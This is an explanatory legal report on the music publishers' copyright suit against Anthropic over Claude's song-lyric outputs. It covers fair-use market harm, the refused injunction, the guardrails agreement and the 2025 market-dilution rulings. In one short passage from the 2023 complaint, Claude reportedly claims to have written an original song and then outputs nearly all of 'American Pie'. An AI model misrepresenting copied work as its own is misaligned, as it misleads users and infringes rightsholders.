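# The Music Publishers' Market-Harm Case Against Claude and Its Count of Nearly 120,000 Lyric Requests

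## The lawsuit and the legal test for market harm

In the US copyright lawsuit *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a group of music publishers accuse Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, of copying their song lyrics without permission. The publishers are Concord, ABKCO and several Universal Music Publishing Group companies. They own or control compositions, meaning the words and music of songs. Recordings are separate property and usually belong to record companies. Anthropic included lyrics in Claude's training text, and the publishers say that Claude then supplied those lyrics to people who asked for them. They also say that Claude writes new lyrics that compete with songwriters' work. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, their lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for such "synthetic" lyrics in six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic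 Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

The publishers sued in Nashville on 18 October 2023. The case is now before Judge Eumi Lee in the federal court in San Jose, California. Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) puts Concord's catalogue at more than 800,000 works and lists Sam Cooke, Mick Jagger and Keith Richards among ABKCO's songwriters. The suit covers only 499 songs from the publishers' catalogues, known as the works in suit. Publishers make their living from licensing. A website that displays lyrics, for instance, pays for the right to do so, and the songwriter gets a share. The publishers complained that Anthropic had never even tried to obtain a licence.

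The count of nearly 120,000 requests and the related arguments about market harm come from the 2023 case, which is easy to confuse with other music cases against Anthropic. Music publishers brought a separate suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 works, and Sony and Warner have since sued over what they describe as tens of thousands of songs, as Hong (2026) reported in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*.

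### How a model can both repeat lyrics and write them

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to predict how a text continues. During training, the developer gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) with what the author wrote, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely next time. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text. The finished model consists of the adjusted numbers and does not contain a file of songs.

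This process gives the model two abilities. One is reproducing text it has seen many times, which engineers call memorisation. Some passages occur online again and again in exactly the same words. Popular lyrics are a good example, since many sites carry them and a chorus repeats within the song. Each repetition pushes the model's numbers in the same direction, until the opening line of a famous song is enough for the model to produce the next line, and the one after. The other ability is writing new text. Most text has a fainter effect on the numbers, but a few thousand different break-up songs teach the model general patterns, such as which words rhyme, how long a verse runs and where a chorus tends to fall. It can then write a break-up song that matches none of those songs.

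Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of good answers so that it responds to requests. They also add guardrails to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text. According to Knowing Machines' *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the publishers allege infringement at three points in this process: when Anthropic first gathered the lyrics, when it copied them again for fine-tuning, and when Claude gave them to users.

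*Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares Claude's learning to the way people read and absorb themes. Anthropic has also called any lyrics that got past its guardrails a "bug" and not a "feature", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. The publishers reply that Claude only assembles imitations from statistical correlations. The comparison with reading works fairly well for new songs but less well for recitation, because a person who has learned a song by heart still needs permission to publish the words.

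### Copies, reworkings and new lyrics

The case turns on three kinds of output, and the law treats them differently.

A copy is an output that reproduces an existing lyric word for word or nearly so. According to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers' investigators asked Claude for the words of each of the 499 songs and got a verbatim or near-verbatim version every time. The publishers hired a linguist, Robert Leonard, who compared the texts and confirmed the overlap. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarizes Anthropic's brief in *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic argues that the person who types the request is the direct infringer, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples, and that it has long had guardrails and has since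 strengthened them. If the guardrails now work, copies mainly concern past conduct, and the publishers' argument about the future must rely more on the other kinds of output.

A reworking alters recognisable lines from an existing lyric or mixes them with other text, as in a mash-up of two songs. Copyright owners hold the exclusive right to make derivative works, so a reworking can infringe even though much of it is new. The publishers compare these outputs to commercial remixes, for which a musician would need a licence. Judge Lee seems less sure. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she said at the October hearing that mash-up lyrics might be fair use.

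New lyrics, which the publishers call synthetic lyrics, reproduce no existing song. Copyright protects an author's particular words but not a theme, genre or style, so a new song about a long drive home does not infringe merely by resembling others on that subject. The publishers' argument does not depend on the new lyrics infringing. They treat those lyrics as a consequence of earlier copying in training and ask the court to count the resulting harm against Anthropic. Their example is an advertiser who gets jingle lyrics from Claude instead of paying a commercial songwriter. Under this theory, called market dilution, a model trained on works can flood their market with new works of the same kind.

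The connection between the copying and the harm is much looser for new lyrics than for copies. When Claude recites "American Pie", Anthropic's training text must have contained that song. Nobody can trace a new jingle to particular songs, and the 499 works in the lawsuit are a tiny part of what Claude learned from.

The request also does not determine the kind of output. The publishers alleged in 2023 that Claude sometimes answered a request for a song on some topic with lines from songs they owned. A request for new lyrics might therefore produce new lyrics, a reworking or a copy, and someone has to read the answer to tell which. At a further hearing on 30 October, the judge said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

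### The four fair-use factors

Anthropic's main defence is fair use, the rule of US law that permits some copying without permission. Congress wrote the rule into section 107 of the Copyright Act, giving criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples. The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights* lists four factors that courts must consider: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on its market. Judges weigh all four together in light of copyright's purpose, rather than counting how many favour each side.

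The argument about purpose is mostly about whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose rather than merely repackaging the original. Anthropic says that training is transformative because it teaches a general-purpose model how language works. It relies on two 2025 rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges accepted that argument for training on books. The publishers rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the foundation over a magazine licence for Warhol's portrait of Prince, which was based on a photographer's picture. Under *Warhol*, this factor is unlikely to favour a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original unless there is some further justification. The publishers say that Claude's lyrics serve exactly the same purpose as theirs.

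The second factor is the nature of the work. Courts protect creative writing more strongly than factual writing, and a federal appeals court has placed song lyrics at the core of copyright. The third factor is the amount taken, and the publishers say that Anthropic used all or nearly all of each song.

### Who must prove what about the market

Under the U.S. Code, the fourth factor is the effect of the use on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". The word "potential" means the factor also covers sales and licences that the owner could reasonably expect to make later, including licences for derivative works.

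Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to prove it. The leading example is *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a dispute over 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman." The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a commercial parody could be fair use. But 2 Live Crew's song was rap as well as parody, and the group had produced no evidence about its effect on the market for an ordinary, non-parody rap version. Because the group had to prove fair use, the Court held that it was not entitled to win without a trial when this evidence was missing.

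The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Lee, took the same position in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). ComicMix had prepared a book that merged Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with *Star Trek*. The judges rejected its fair-use defence and said that the burden of proof lies "unequivocally" with the defendant. Concord Music Group and the other publishers quote that passage in their motion. The decision also helps their case on reworked lyrics, because ComicMix's book was itself a mash-up.

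Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, told Judge Lee that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model, but Anthropic formally has the burden of proof on market harm. That gives the publishers only limited help, because a defendant can meet its burden with modest evidence if the other side offers nothing to contradict it. In *Kadrey*, the authors lost to Meta largely because they lacked evidence, even though Meta had the burden. The publishers are in a better position if they have evidence of their own.

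The publishers do not have to prove that they have already lost money. Under *Campbell*, courts consider not only the harm the defendant has caused but also what would follow from "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant". The Ninth Circuit applied this in *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), in which a publisher had used a photographer's pictures of a short-lived Death Valley lake in an online article without a licence. One unlicensed article costs a photographer very little, but if every website did the same, there would be no licences left to sell. The court held that this was enough to count against fair use.

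The two decisions set slightly different thresholds. *Campbell* refers to a "substantially adverse impact" on the potential market, while *McGucken* requires only that the practice, once widespread, would affect that market adversely. The outcome also depends heavily on how a judge defines the practice. If every chatbot gave people the words of existing songs for free, it is hard to see why anyone would pay for a lyrics licence. But if the practice is defined as training a general-purpose model on text from the web, lyrics included, the judge has to estimate how much songwriting work such models would take over if they were widespread, which is far more speculative. Under this test, a count of requests to one chatbot serves more as a clue to how people would behave if every AI company did what Anthropic did than as a measure of damage already done.

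### Which kinds of harm count

Some harm to a work's sales falls outside the fourth factor. A savage parody may cause the original's sales to collapse by leaving listeners unable to take it seriously, but the Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that copyright gives the owner no remedy for this, just as it gives none for a scathing review. Copyright protects against market substitution, where people take the defendant's version in place of the original or a licensed copy. The Court reasoned that a pure parody seldom substitutes for its target because the two usually serve different functions in the market. If a parody does more than criticize, judges must also consider whether the rest of it substitutes for something the owner could have licensed.

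Copies of lyrics plainly substitute for the originals, and reworkings may too. New lyrics are harder to classify. They do not criticise the publishers' songs, so Anthropic cannot rely on the exception for criticism, and they are not versions of those songs either. They compete as one songwriter's work competes with another's, and copyright has never protected songwriters from that. Someone who grew up on the Rolling Stones and now writes songs that draw listeners away from them owes ABKCO nothing. The publishers answer that Anthropic made unlicensed copies on the way to becoming a competitor, and that a machine can produce lyrics faster and in greater quantity than any human rival could. Judges have disagreed on whether that is enough to turn ordinary competition into harm under the fourth factor.

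### What each side must show to win without a trial

Both sides have asked Judge Lee for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. She can grant it only where there is no genuine dispute about a material fact, meaning one that could change the result. On 23 March 2026, the publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic directly infringed all 499 works, both in training and in Claude's output, and that fair use does not excuse it. Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April, asking for a ruling that training was fair use and for judgment on several other claims, including claims that it was liable for its users' infringement. Anthropic says the publishers dropped those user-infringement claims the night before it filed.

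The two motions face different standards on fair use because Anthropic bears the burden of proving it. To win its motion, Anthropic must present evidence so strong that no reasonable jury could reject the defence, even when the judge gives the publishers the benefit of every doubt. The publishers must meet the same standard on ownership and copying, but they can win on fair use by showing that Anthropic's evidence is insufficient even when read as generously as possible. Judge Lee may also deny both motions, or decide some issues now and leave others for later.

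Market harm is the issue most likely to raise a genuine dispute of fact. Under *Google v. Oracle* (2021), judges decide whether a use is fair, but a jury can decide the underlying facts, including whether the copying harmed a market. The publishers argue that AI-written songs are crowding streaming services and charts, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Anthropic points out that Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication" that AI was materially diluting royalties. A reasonable jury might believe either account, and a judge should not choose between them at summary judgment.

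But a disputed fact can force a trial only if it is material, and here that depends on the legal question of whether competition from lyrics that copy nothing counts under the fourth factor. If Judge Lee decides that it does not, it won't matter how many songs with words by Claude reach Spotify or whose royalties they reduce, and she can set aside the dispute over new lyrics and rule on the copies and reworkings. If she decides that it does, a jury would have to decide the size of the harm and Claude's share in it, unless one side's evidence is too weak to put before a jury.

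## 2023 to 2025: the first market-harm claims and the failed injunction

When the publishers sued in October 2023, their market-harm argument was mainly about Claude's copies of lyrics. Lyric websites and the aggregators that supply them already paid to show people lyrics, and Claude was giving out the same words without a licence. In the complaint, Concord Music Group and the other publishers said that people who get lyrics from Claude do not visit the sites that pay for them. They called Claude's copies a "market substitute" for their works, and said that Anthropic was competing unfairly with those sites and undermining present and future licensing.

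This is the simplest form of market substitution. It depends on people using Claude to look up lyrics, and the publishers gave no figures for how many did. They also didn't quantify their losses, saying that Anthropic's copying was so extensive that nobody could estimate the financial damage.

The complaint also covered requests for new songs that Claude answered with existing lyrics. In one example, asked to "Write me a song about the death of Buddy Holly", Claude claimed to have written a song titled "The Day the Music Died", then gave nearly all of Don McLean's "American Pie", to which Universal owns the copyright. The request had mentioned neither McLean nor that song. In 2023 the publishers objected that Claude had failed to write anything new. By 2026 they were using the same kind of request to argue almost the opposite, that Claude's lyrics were new and competed with songwriters' work.

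In the complaint, the publishers came closest to that later argument when they warned that Anthropic would supplant human creativity with "automated infringements that simulate genuine expressive works". They were still objecting to infringements, and did not say that a lyric that copied nothing would harm them.

### The request for an injunction

On 16 November 2023 the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win, that they would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness between the parties and the public interest both favoured the order. Harm is irreparable if money paid later cannot make up for it. Anthropic bears the burden of proving fair use, but for the injunction the publishers had to prove harm before they had gathered most of their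 evidence.

The publishers wanted Anthropic to keep Claude from giving out their lyrics and to stop using those lyrics to train future models. The economist Michael Smith supported their motion for an injunction with a written declaration made under penalty of perjury. He said that Claude's copies lowered the market value of lyrics, reduced demand for licences and hindered the publishers' negotiations.

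In its opposition brief, Anthropic (2024) argued that Smith had cited no data, studies or financial reports to support that opinion, and had not said that licence fees had fallen since Claude's release. It added that the publishers had no evidence of anyone but themselves and their agents getting these lyrics from Claude, and that ordinary people had little reason to try because the lyrics were already on free websites. It also argued that a business that pays to show lyrics in karaoke videos was unlikely to stop paying because Anthropic had trained a model on the same songs.

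A lyric site can be free to its readers and still pay the publishers, so the publishers may lose money when a reader switches to Claude. That weakens the point about free websites. The missing data was a more serious problem, and it remained one when the judge ruled more than a year later.

The court in Nashville never decided the motion. In June 2024 it held that it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to California, where the publishers renewed their request on 1 August. They now said continued copying would "irreversibly damage the licensing market for lyrics", according to Complete Music Update's *Using lyrics without permission has not caused any "irreparable harm"* (2024). Judge Lee heard the lawyers in a four-hour session on 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024).

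### The agreement on guardrails

By then the two sides were close to agreement on Claude's outputs. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic had added guardrails after the publishers sued, and the publishers now asked only that Anthropic keep them, though they thought them "far from perfect". Judge Lee had strongly recommended an agreement at the hearing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). The lawyers signed one on 30 December 2024, and she approved it on 2 January 2025.

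Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that lyrics are still getting past the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and explain in detail how it will fix the problem, or state plainly that it does not intend to. The publishers can also go back to the judge. The agreement covers every composition the publishers own or control, not just the 500 listed in the complaint (now 499), and it covers reworkings as well as copies.

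The publishers later said that Anthropic had "conceded the merits" of their claims about outputs by signing the agreement. The text does not support this, because both sides agreed that nothing in it was an admission of liability or wrongdoing. A company can also promise to keep a safeguard it already has without accepting that the law requires it.

The agreement gave the publishers useful protection, but it also made the rest of their motion harder to win. Their clearest account of lost business was about people getting lyrics from Claude instead of a licensed site. With that part settled, they had to show that training would harm them even if Claude never repeated a line of their songs.

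### Why Judge Lee refused the rest

Judge Lee denied the remaining request on 25 March 2025. She first had trouble determining which songs it covered. The publishers wanted to bar Anthropic from training future models on lyrics to any composition they owned or controlled, unless it had a licence. They did not ask Anthropic to retrain or withdraw existing models, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. But the order could have applied to hundreds of thousands of songs, including songs the publishers had not yet acquired, and they had not said how many there were or how Anthropic should identify them.

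Courts can punish a company for disobeying an injunction, so the company has to be able to tell what the order forbids. According to Anthropic's brief, when the publishers were earlier asked for a list, they pointed to a public catalogue of song titles without the lyrics. Judge Lee was also concerned that the order might protect songs the publishers had not shown they owned. She was objecting here to how the request was drafted, and limiting it to the listed songs would have resolved much of that objection, but not the separate problem with the evidence of harm.

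The publishers claimed harm to reputation and to licensing. On reputation, they said that they and their songwriters were losing control of the songs and credit for them, and that Claude mixed their lyrics with other text in ways a songwriter would never have allowed. Judge Lee replied that these complaints were largely about outputs, which the agreement had already dealt with. *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025) quotes at length her criticism that the declarations largely repeated one another and called unlicensed use "damaging" without explaining how training in particular had damaged anyone. She accepted that artists value control over their work. But every infringement takes away some control, so if that were enough, every copyright owner who sued would be entitled to an injunction, an idea the Ninth Circuit has rejected.

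The claim about existing licences also failed for lack of evidence. The publishers could not point to a lost deal or to a licensee that had negotiated better terms because of Claude. Judge Lee found no evidence that training had reduced the fees paid by aggregators, lyric websites or other licensees, and said these businesses "provide entirely different services and do not compete with Claude".

She was considering only the effect of training, with guardrails in place, so the remark is a narrower rejection of the complaint's theory that Claude rivaled lyric sites than it first appears. A chatbot might well substitute for a lyric site if it recites "Halo" on request, but not if it refuses. The remark does not settle whether Claude's earlier copies did any harm.

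The publishers' other licensing argument concerned the training licences that some AI companies had begun to buy from copyright owners. They said that if Anthropic kept using lyrics for free, other developers would expect to do the same, and the publishers would permanently lose bargaining power. Judge Lee found no details to support this either. The declarations did not explain how Anthropic's conduct had affected talks with any other AI company, or how it would damage the market as a whole.

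The publishers also faced a legal difficulty, because whether training is fair use was still an open question. If it is, AI companies don't need training licences, and the publishers have lost no fee they were owed. Judge Lee said that the publishers were in effect asking her to draw the boundaries of the market for training licences before that question was settled, and she would not grant an injunction to protect licensing rights that no court had yet established.

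She also held that money could make up for any loss the publishers did prove. Anthropic had argued in its brief that music publishers routinely license lyrics, so a court could start from existing contracts when calculating damages. It also pointed to statutory damages, which a court can award for each infringed work without proof of the exact loss. Judge Lee applied similar reasoning to training licences. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports that, by the publishers' own evidence, that market had grown during the lawsuit. If other developers were paying for training material, their payments would help a court work out what Anthropic owed.

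This part of the ruling was awkward for both sides. Evidence of a growing licensing market undercut the publishers' claim that Anthropic was stifling it, but would help them show under the fourth factor that such a market existed. Anthropic won the motion, yet it had told the court in 2024 that no workable market in licences for training general-purpose models could exist, because training them requires text from far too many owners. The evidence of growth does not refute that argument, since a developer can license one newspaper's archive without being able to license everything it uses. It also does not establish that anyone was buying lyrics for training.

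### What the ruling left open

Judge Lee denied the motion because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. She therefore did not consider whether they were likely to win the case, or decide whether training on lyrics is fair use. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the rejection of a "disruptive and amorphous request", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Company Anthropic Wins Early Round in Music Publishers' Copyright Case* (2025), while the publishers called the ruling narrow and said they would pursue damages.

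The publishers were right on this point. A loss that money can repair does not justify a preliminary injunction, but it can still count against fair use under the fourth factor, on which Anthropic bears the burden of proof. Neither of the harms they claimed in the motion depended on competition from new lyrics, so Judge Lee did not need to decide whether such competition counts. Her criticism of the evidence was harder for the publishers to dismiss, because a declaration with no explanation of how training costs a publisher money is weak evidence under either test.

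The next day, 26 March, Judge Lee dismissed the claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by its users, but she gave the publishers 30 days to amend them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics, and had not shown that Anthropic knew or had reason to know of any user's infringement. The motion did not cover the claim that Anthropic itself had infringed, which went ahead. The publishers revised the user claims, and in October 2025 Judge Lee refused to dismiss them. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the publishers still had to prove that users had infringed.

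For that they needed evidence of real users' questions and Claude's answers. In March 2025, a magistrate judge had ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of its user records. Those records could show demand for lyrics, but not how much money anyone lost because of it. To show a loss, the publishers needed evidence such as a lyric site that had cut its payments because readers were turning to Claude, or an advertiser that had used Claude instead of a songwriter. For training licences, the most useful evidence would be that an AI company had paid a known price for lyrics. The publishers would develop this argument in March 2026.

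The publishers also needed to connect the loss to training, which was harder for copied lyrics when guardrails blocked them. New lyrics offered a way around this problem, because guardrails that block existing songs do not stop Claude from writing original ones. If the publishers could show that people used Claude's songs when they would otherwise have paid for a songwriter's work, they would have evidence of a loss that continued even when the guardrails worked perfectly.

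## 2025: courts and the Copyright Office divide over market dilution

Such evidence would help the publishers only if the loss counts as market harm under fair-use law. When an advertiser gets a jingle from Claude instead of hiring a songwriter, the songwriter loses a fee even though the lyric copies nothing. In early 2025, no US court had decided a fair-use case on such a loss. By the end of June, the U.S. Copyright Office and one federal judge had taken the view that it can count, and another federal judge had ruled that it cannot.

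The theory of market dilution rests on the copying done for training, because the competing works made with the model may all be lawful. A developer copies protected works to train a model, the training makes the model better at writing, and people use it to produce new works that take sales or attention from the copied ones. Supporters say this competition is an effect of the copying, so a judge must weigh it under the fourth factor.

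### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a rival that repeated nothing

The first of the 2025 rulings concerned a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service lawyers use to look up court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each decision. A start-up called Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer questions in ordinary English with passages from judges' opinions, and it needed examples for training. According to the later appeal ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The contractor's staff used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions.

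In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he counted the third factor, the amount taken, in Ross's favour because its customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. He still found market harm, and Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that he saw an effect on Westlaw's legal-research business and on Thomson Reuters' right to sell its data for AI training. In 2023 he had left the question of market harm to a jury, but he now held that Ross, which had the burden of proof, had not produced enough evidence that those markets would not be harmed.

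Judge Bibas therefore counted harm from a product that repeated none of the copied text, which supporters of dilution can fairly cite. But the competition was direct, since Ross advertised itself against Westlaw and some law firms switched. Nobody had to estimate how a large volume of new writing would affect the market for headnotes, because Ross had built one research service to replace another. Its system also generated no text of its own. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology "decidedly niche". The nearest equivalent in music would be a company that trained a lyric-writing service on a publisher's catalogue and then sold it to that publisher's clients, whereas people use Claude for many things besides lyrics.

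### The Copyright Office's report

On 9 May 2025 the Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. The Office thought that whether training was fair use would depend on the case. It expected noncommercial research to be fair use if the model's outputs did not reproduce the works. It was much more doubtful about companies that copy vast numbers of works to produce material that competes with those works.

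On the fourth factor, the Office counted lost sales, lost licensing opportunities and dilution. It acknowledged that dilution was new ground for the law, but argued that the statute covers it because Congress referred to the "effect" of a use without limiting it to the effect of copies. The Office thought models could produce writing, pictures and music so quickly and in such quantity that they might seriously dilute the markets for the kinds of work they were trained on. It said, for example, that thousands of AI-written romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written romances in the training data. It also mentioned royalty pools, which streaming services divide among rightsholders in proportion to streams, so that streams of AI-made tracks reduce everyone else's share.

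This was closer to the music publishers' situation than anything in *Ross*. But judges do not have to follow the Office's reading of the statute, and they give it only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The Office also described a risk without measuring how many romance novel sales or streams had been lost, or how much of any loss came from training on protected works rather than from the arrival of AI systems that can write.

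### Bartz v. Anthropic: the comparison with schoolchildren

Six weeks later, a court reached the opposite conclusion in a case against Anthropic itself. Three authors had sued the company for copying their books to train Claude. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued on 23 June, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the training was fair use. He treated Anthropic's collection of pirated books as a separate use and held that it was not fair.

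The authors argued that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs. Judge Alsup assumed this was true, so their lack of sales figures made no difference. He wrote that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. He held that no amount of such competition is "the kind of competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act", because Congress passed the Act to encourage original works, not to shield authors from competition.

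He cited *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) for that, a Ninth Circuit decision that also binds Judge Lee. Accolade, a video game maker, had copied the code in Sega's game cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The appeals court thought the copying was probably fair use, even though the copying let Accolade sell new games that competed with Sega's.

Earlier in the order, Judge Alsup compared training to learning. People read books, remember them and draw on them when they write, and he thought it "unthinkable" to charge them each time. He accepted that Claude could help weaker writers produce books as well written as the authors' own and in the same categories. But he said Claude gave those writers grammar, composition and style distilled from thousands of works. Copyright does not cover a writer's methods or principles, and his examples included a Ninth Circuit case on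 music theory and chord progressions. He said that someone who memorised all the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe copyright.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A child who reads a library book makes no copy of it, while Anthropic made so many copies of each book that it told the court it could not practically estimate the number. A model can also write much faster than a person. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, called the analogy "absurd" for that second reason in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*. But speed alone does not answer Judge Alsup, because a supporter of dilution still has to explain why a million lawful new novels would do an author harm that copyright recognises if one would not.

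*Bartz* also applies only partly to the publishers' case. The authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone a copy of their books, and Judge Alsup said more than once that such an allegation would make it a different case. The music publishers do allege that Claude gave users copies of their lyrics. His reasoning helps Anthropic a good deal on new lyrics written by Claude, but much less on copies of existing ones.

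### Kadrey v. Meta: the argument for counting dilution

On 25 June, two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected Judge Alsup's reasoning in his own ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta won, but Judge Chhabria spent much of the opinion explaining how other authors might win against Meta.

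He started from the view that copyright's main purpose is to preserve people's incentive to create. If the law lets others copy a book in a way that ruins its market, fewer people will write books. So the main question in almost any fair-use case is whether allowing the sort of copying at issue would substantially diminish the market for the original.

Judge Chhabria reasoned that a person using a language model can produce a book in a small fraction of the usual time and with much less creativity, then sell it or give it away. Some readers will buy that book instead of one by a human author, and others will never come across the human author's book because the online shops are so full. *Campbell* limits the fourth factor to market substitution, so Meta argued that only infringing outputs should count. Judge Chhabria replied that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written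 one has plainly substituted one for the other. He thought this quite unlike the harm from a harsh review, which puts readers off a book without giving them another to read.

Meta also objected that dilution had never made a difference in a copyright case. Judge Chhabria replied that earlier cases usually compared an original with a single later work, which was too little for dilution to matter, since one more spy novel barely affects sales of the others. Earlier digital tools, such as Google's searchable database of books, could at most give people access to all or part of the originals, while a language model can produce millions of competing works. The test in *Campbell* is whether the harm would be substantial if the conduct became widespread, so he thought that the quantity of new works could turn a negligible effect into a decisive one.

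Meta also cited *Sega* for the rule that competition from non-infringing works is legitimate. Judge Chhabria read the case more narrowly than Judge Alsup had. He said Accolade had copied code only to learn how the console worked, and its games gained nothing from Sega's creative expression. Llama, by contrast, learns from word order, word choice and syntax, which are how authors express themselves. Because learning from that expression makes a model write better, he did not regard the competition as legitimate in the sense used in *Sega*.

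He agreed that training a model is highly transformative, but he considered the fourth factor more important than the first, so a developer could have a strong argument about purpose and still lose. He predicted that plaintiffs would often win on dilution. He called the comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy" because a single person with a language model, unlike a pupil, can generate countless competing works.

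### Which works are exposed, and compared with what

Judge Chhabria did not expect dilution to affect all works equally. He thought the most exposed were works people choose for their usefulness and may not care who made, such as news, magazine articles, gardening books and stock images. Lesser-known biographies and ordinary romance and spy novels were also at risk, in his view. He doubted that AI would take many readers from works people seek out by name, such as Agatha Christie's novels, *The Catcher in the Rye* or Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*. He was unsure about memoirs, since people read them because of who wrote them.

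Judge Chhabria mentioned songs only in passing, among the things AI could produce endlessly. On his reasoning, a jingle written to an advertiser's brief is more vulnerable to market dilution than "American Pie", because listeners want to hear that particular song. This makes dilution harder to argue for plaintiffs who sue over famous works. He was most worried about "the next Agatha Christie", a newcomer who goes unnoticed among machine-written books. But the fourth fair-use factor concerns the market for the copied work, and a newcomer who has not yet published anything has no copied work to sue over.

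Judge Chhabria also said that a court should compare Llama as Meta built it with models trained without copyrighted books, rather than with a world without language models. If a model trained only on Dickens and other out-of-copyright authors could flood the romance market just as well, then copying modern romances did no extra damage. He doubted that it could. Evidence in the case suggested that training on books substantially improves a model's creativity and its ability to write at length, and he presumed that a model restricted to old books would perform much worse.

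The opinion is less clear about how much to take out of the training data in this comparison. Judge Chhabria referred to copyrighted books in general when he explained the comparison, but when he listed the evidence the plaintiffs had failed to provide, he asked about a world in which developers could not copy *the plaintiffs'* books. A model trained without any copyrighted books might write noticeably worse fiction, but one trained without the books of thirteen authors would probably write much the same. The rule in *Campbell* about widespread conduct supports the broader comparison, because a judge has to imagine every developer doing what Meta did, presumably to other authors as well. A defendant will prefer the narrower one, and Anthropic and the publishers later argued over whether the 499 songs had made any difference to Claude.

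### Why Meta still won

The authors had hardly argued dilution. They did not mention it in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment, arguing instead that Llama could repeat their books and that they had lost fees for training licences. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) reports that Judge Chhabria repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market.

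Both of the authors' main arguments failed. They argued that Llama could reproduce text from their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Judge Chhabria thought this circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee for that copying. If the missing fee counted as harm, owners would win the fourth factor every time. Judge Alsup had also refused to count lost training fees, which put the two California judges at odds with Judge Bibas and the Copyright Office on this point.

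When Meta asked for summary judgment, the authors referred briefly to an expert's discussion of reports that AI-written books were "flooding Amazon". Judge Chhabria said this raised more questions than it answered. He asked whether Llama could write such books or whether other models had produced them, and whether the books competed with these authors' works, such as Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence. He also asked how many sales they took and how the threat would differ if developers could not copy the authors' books.

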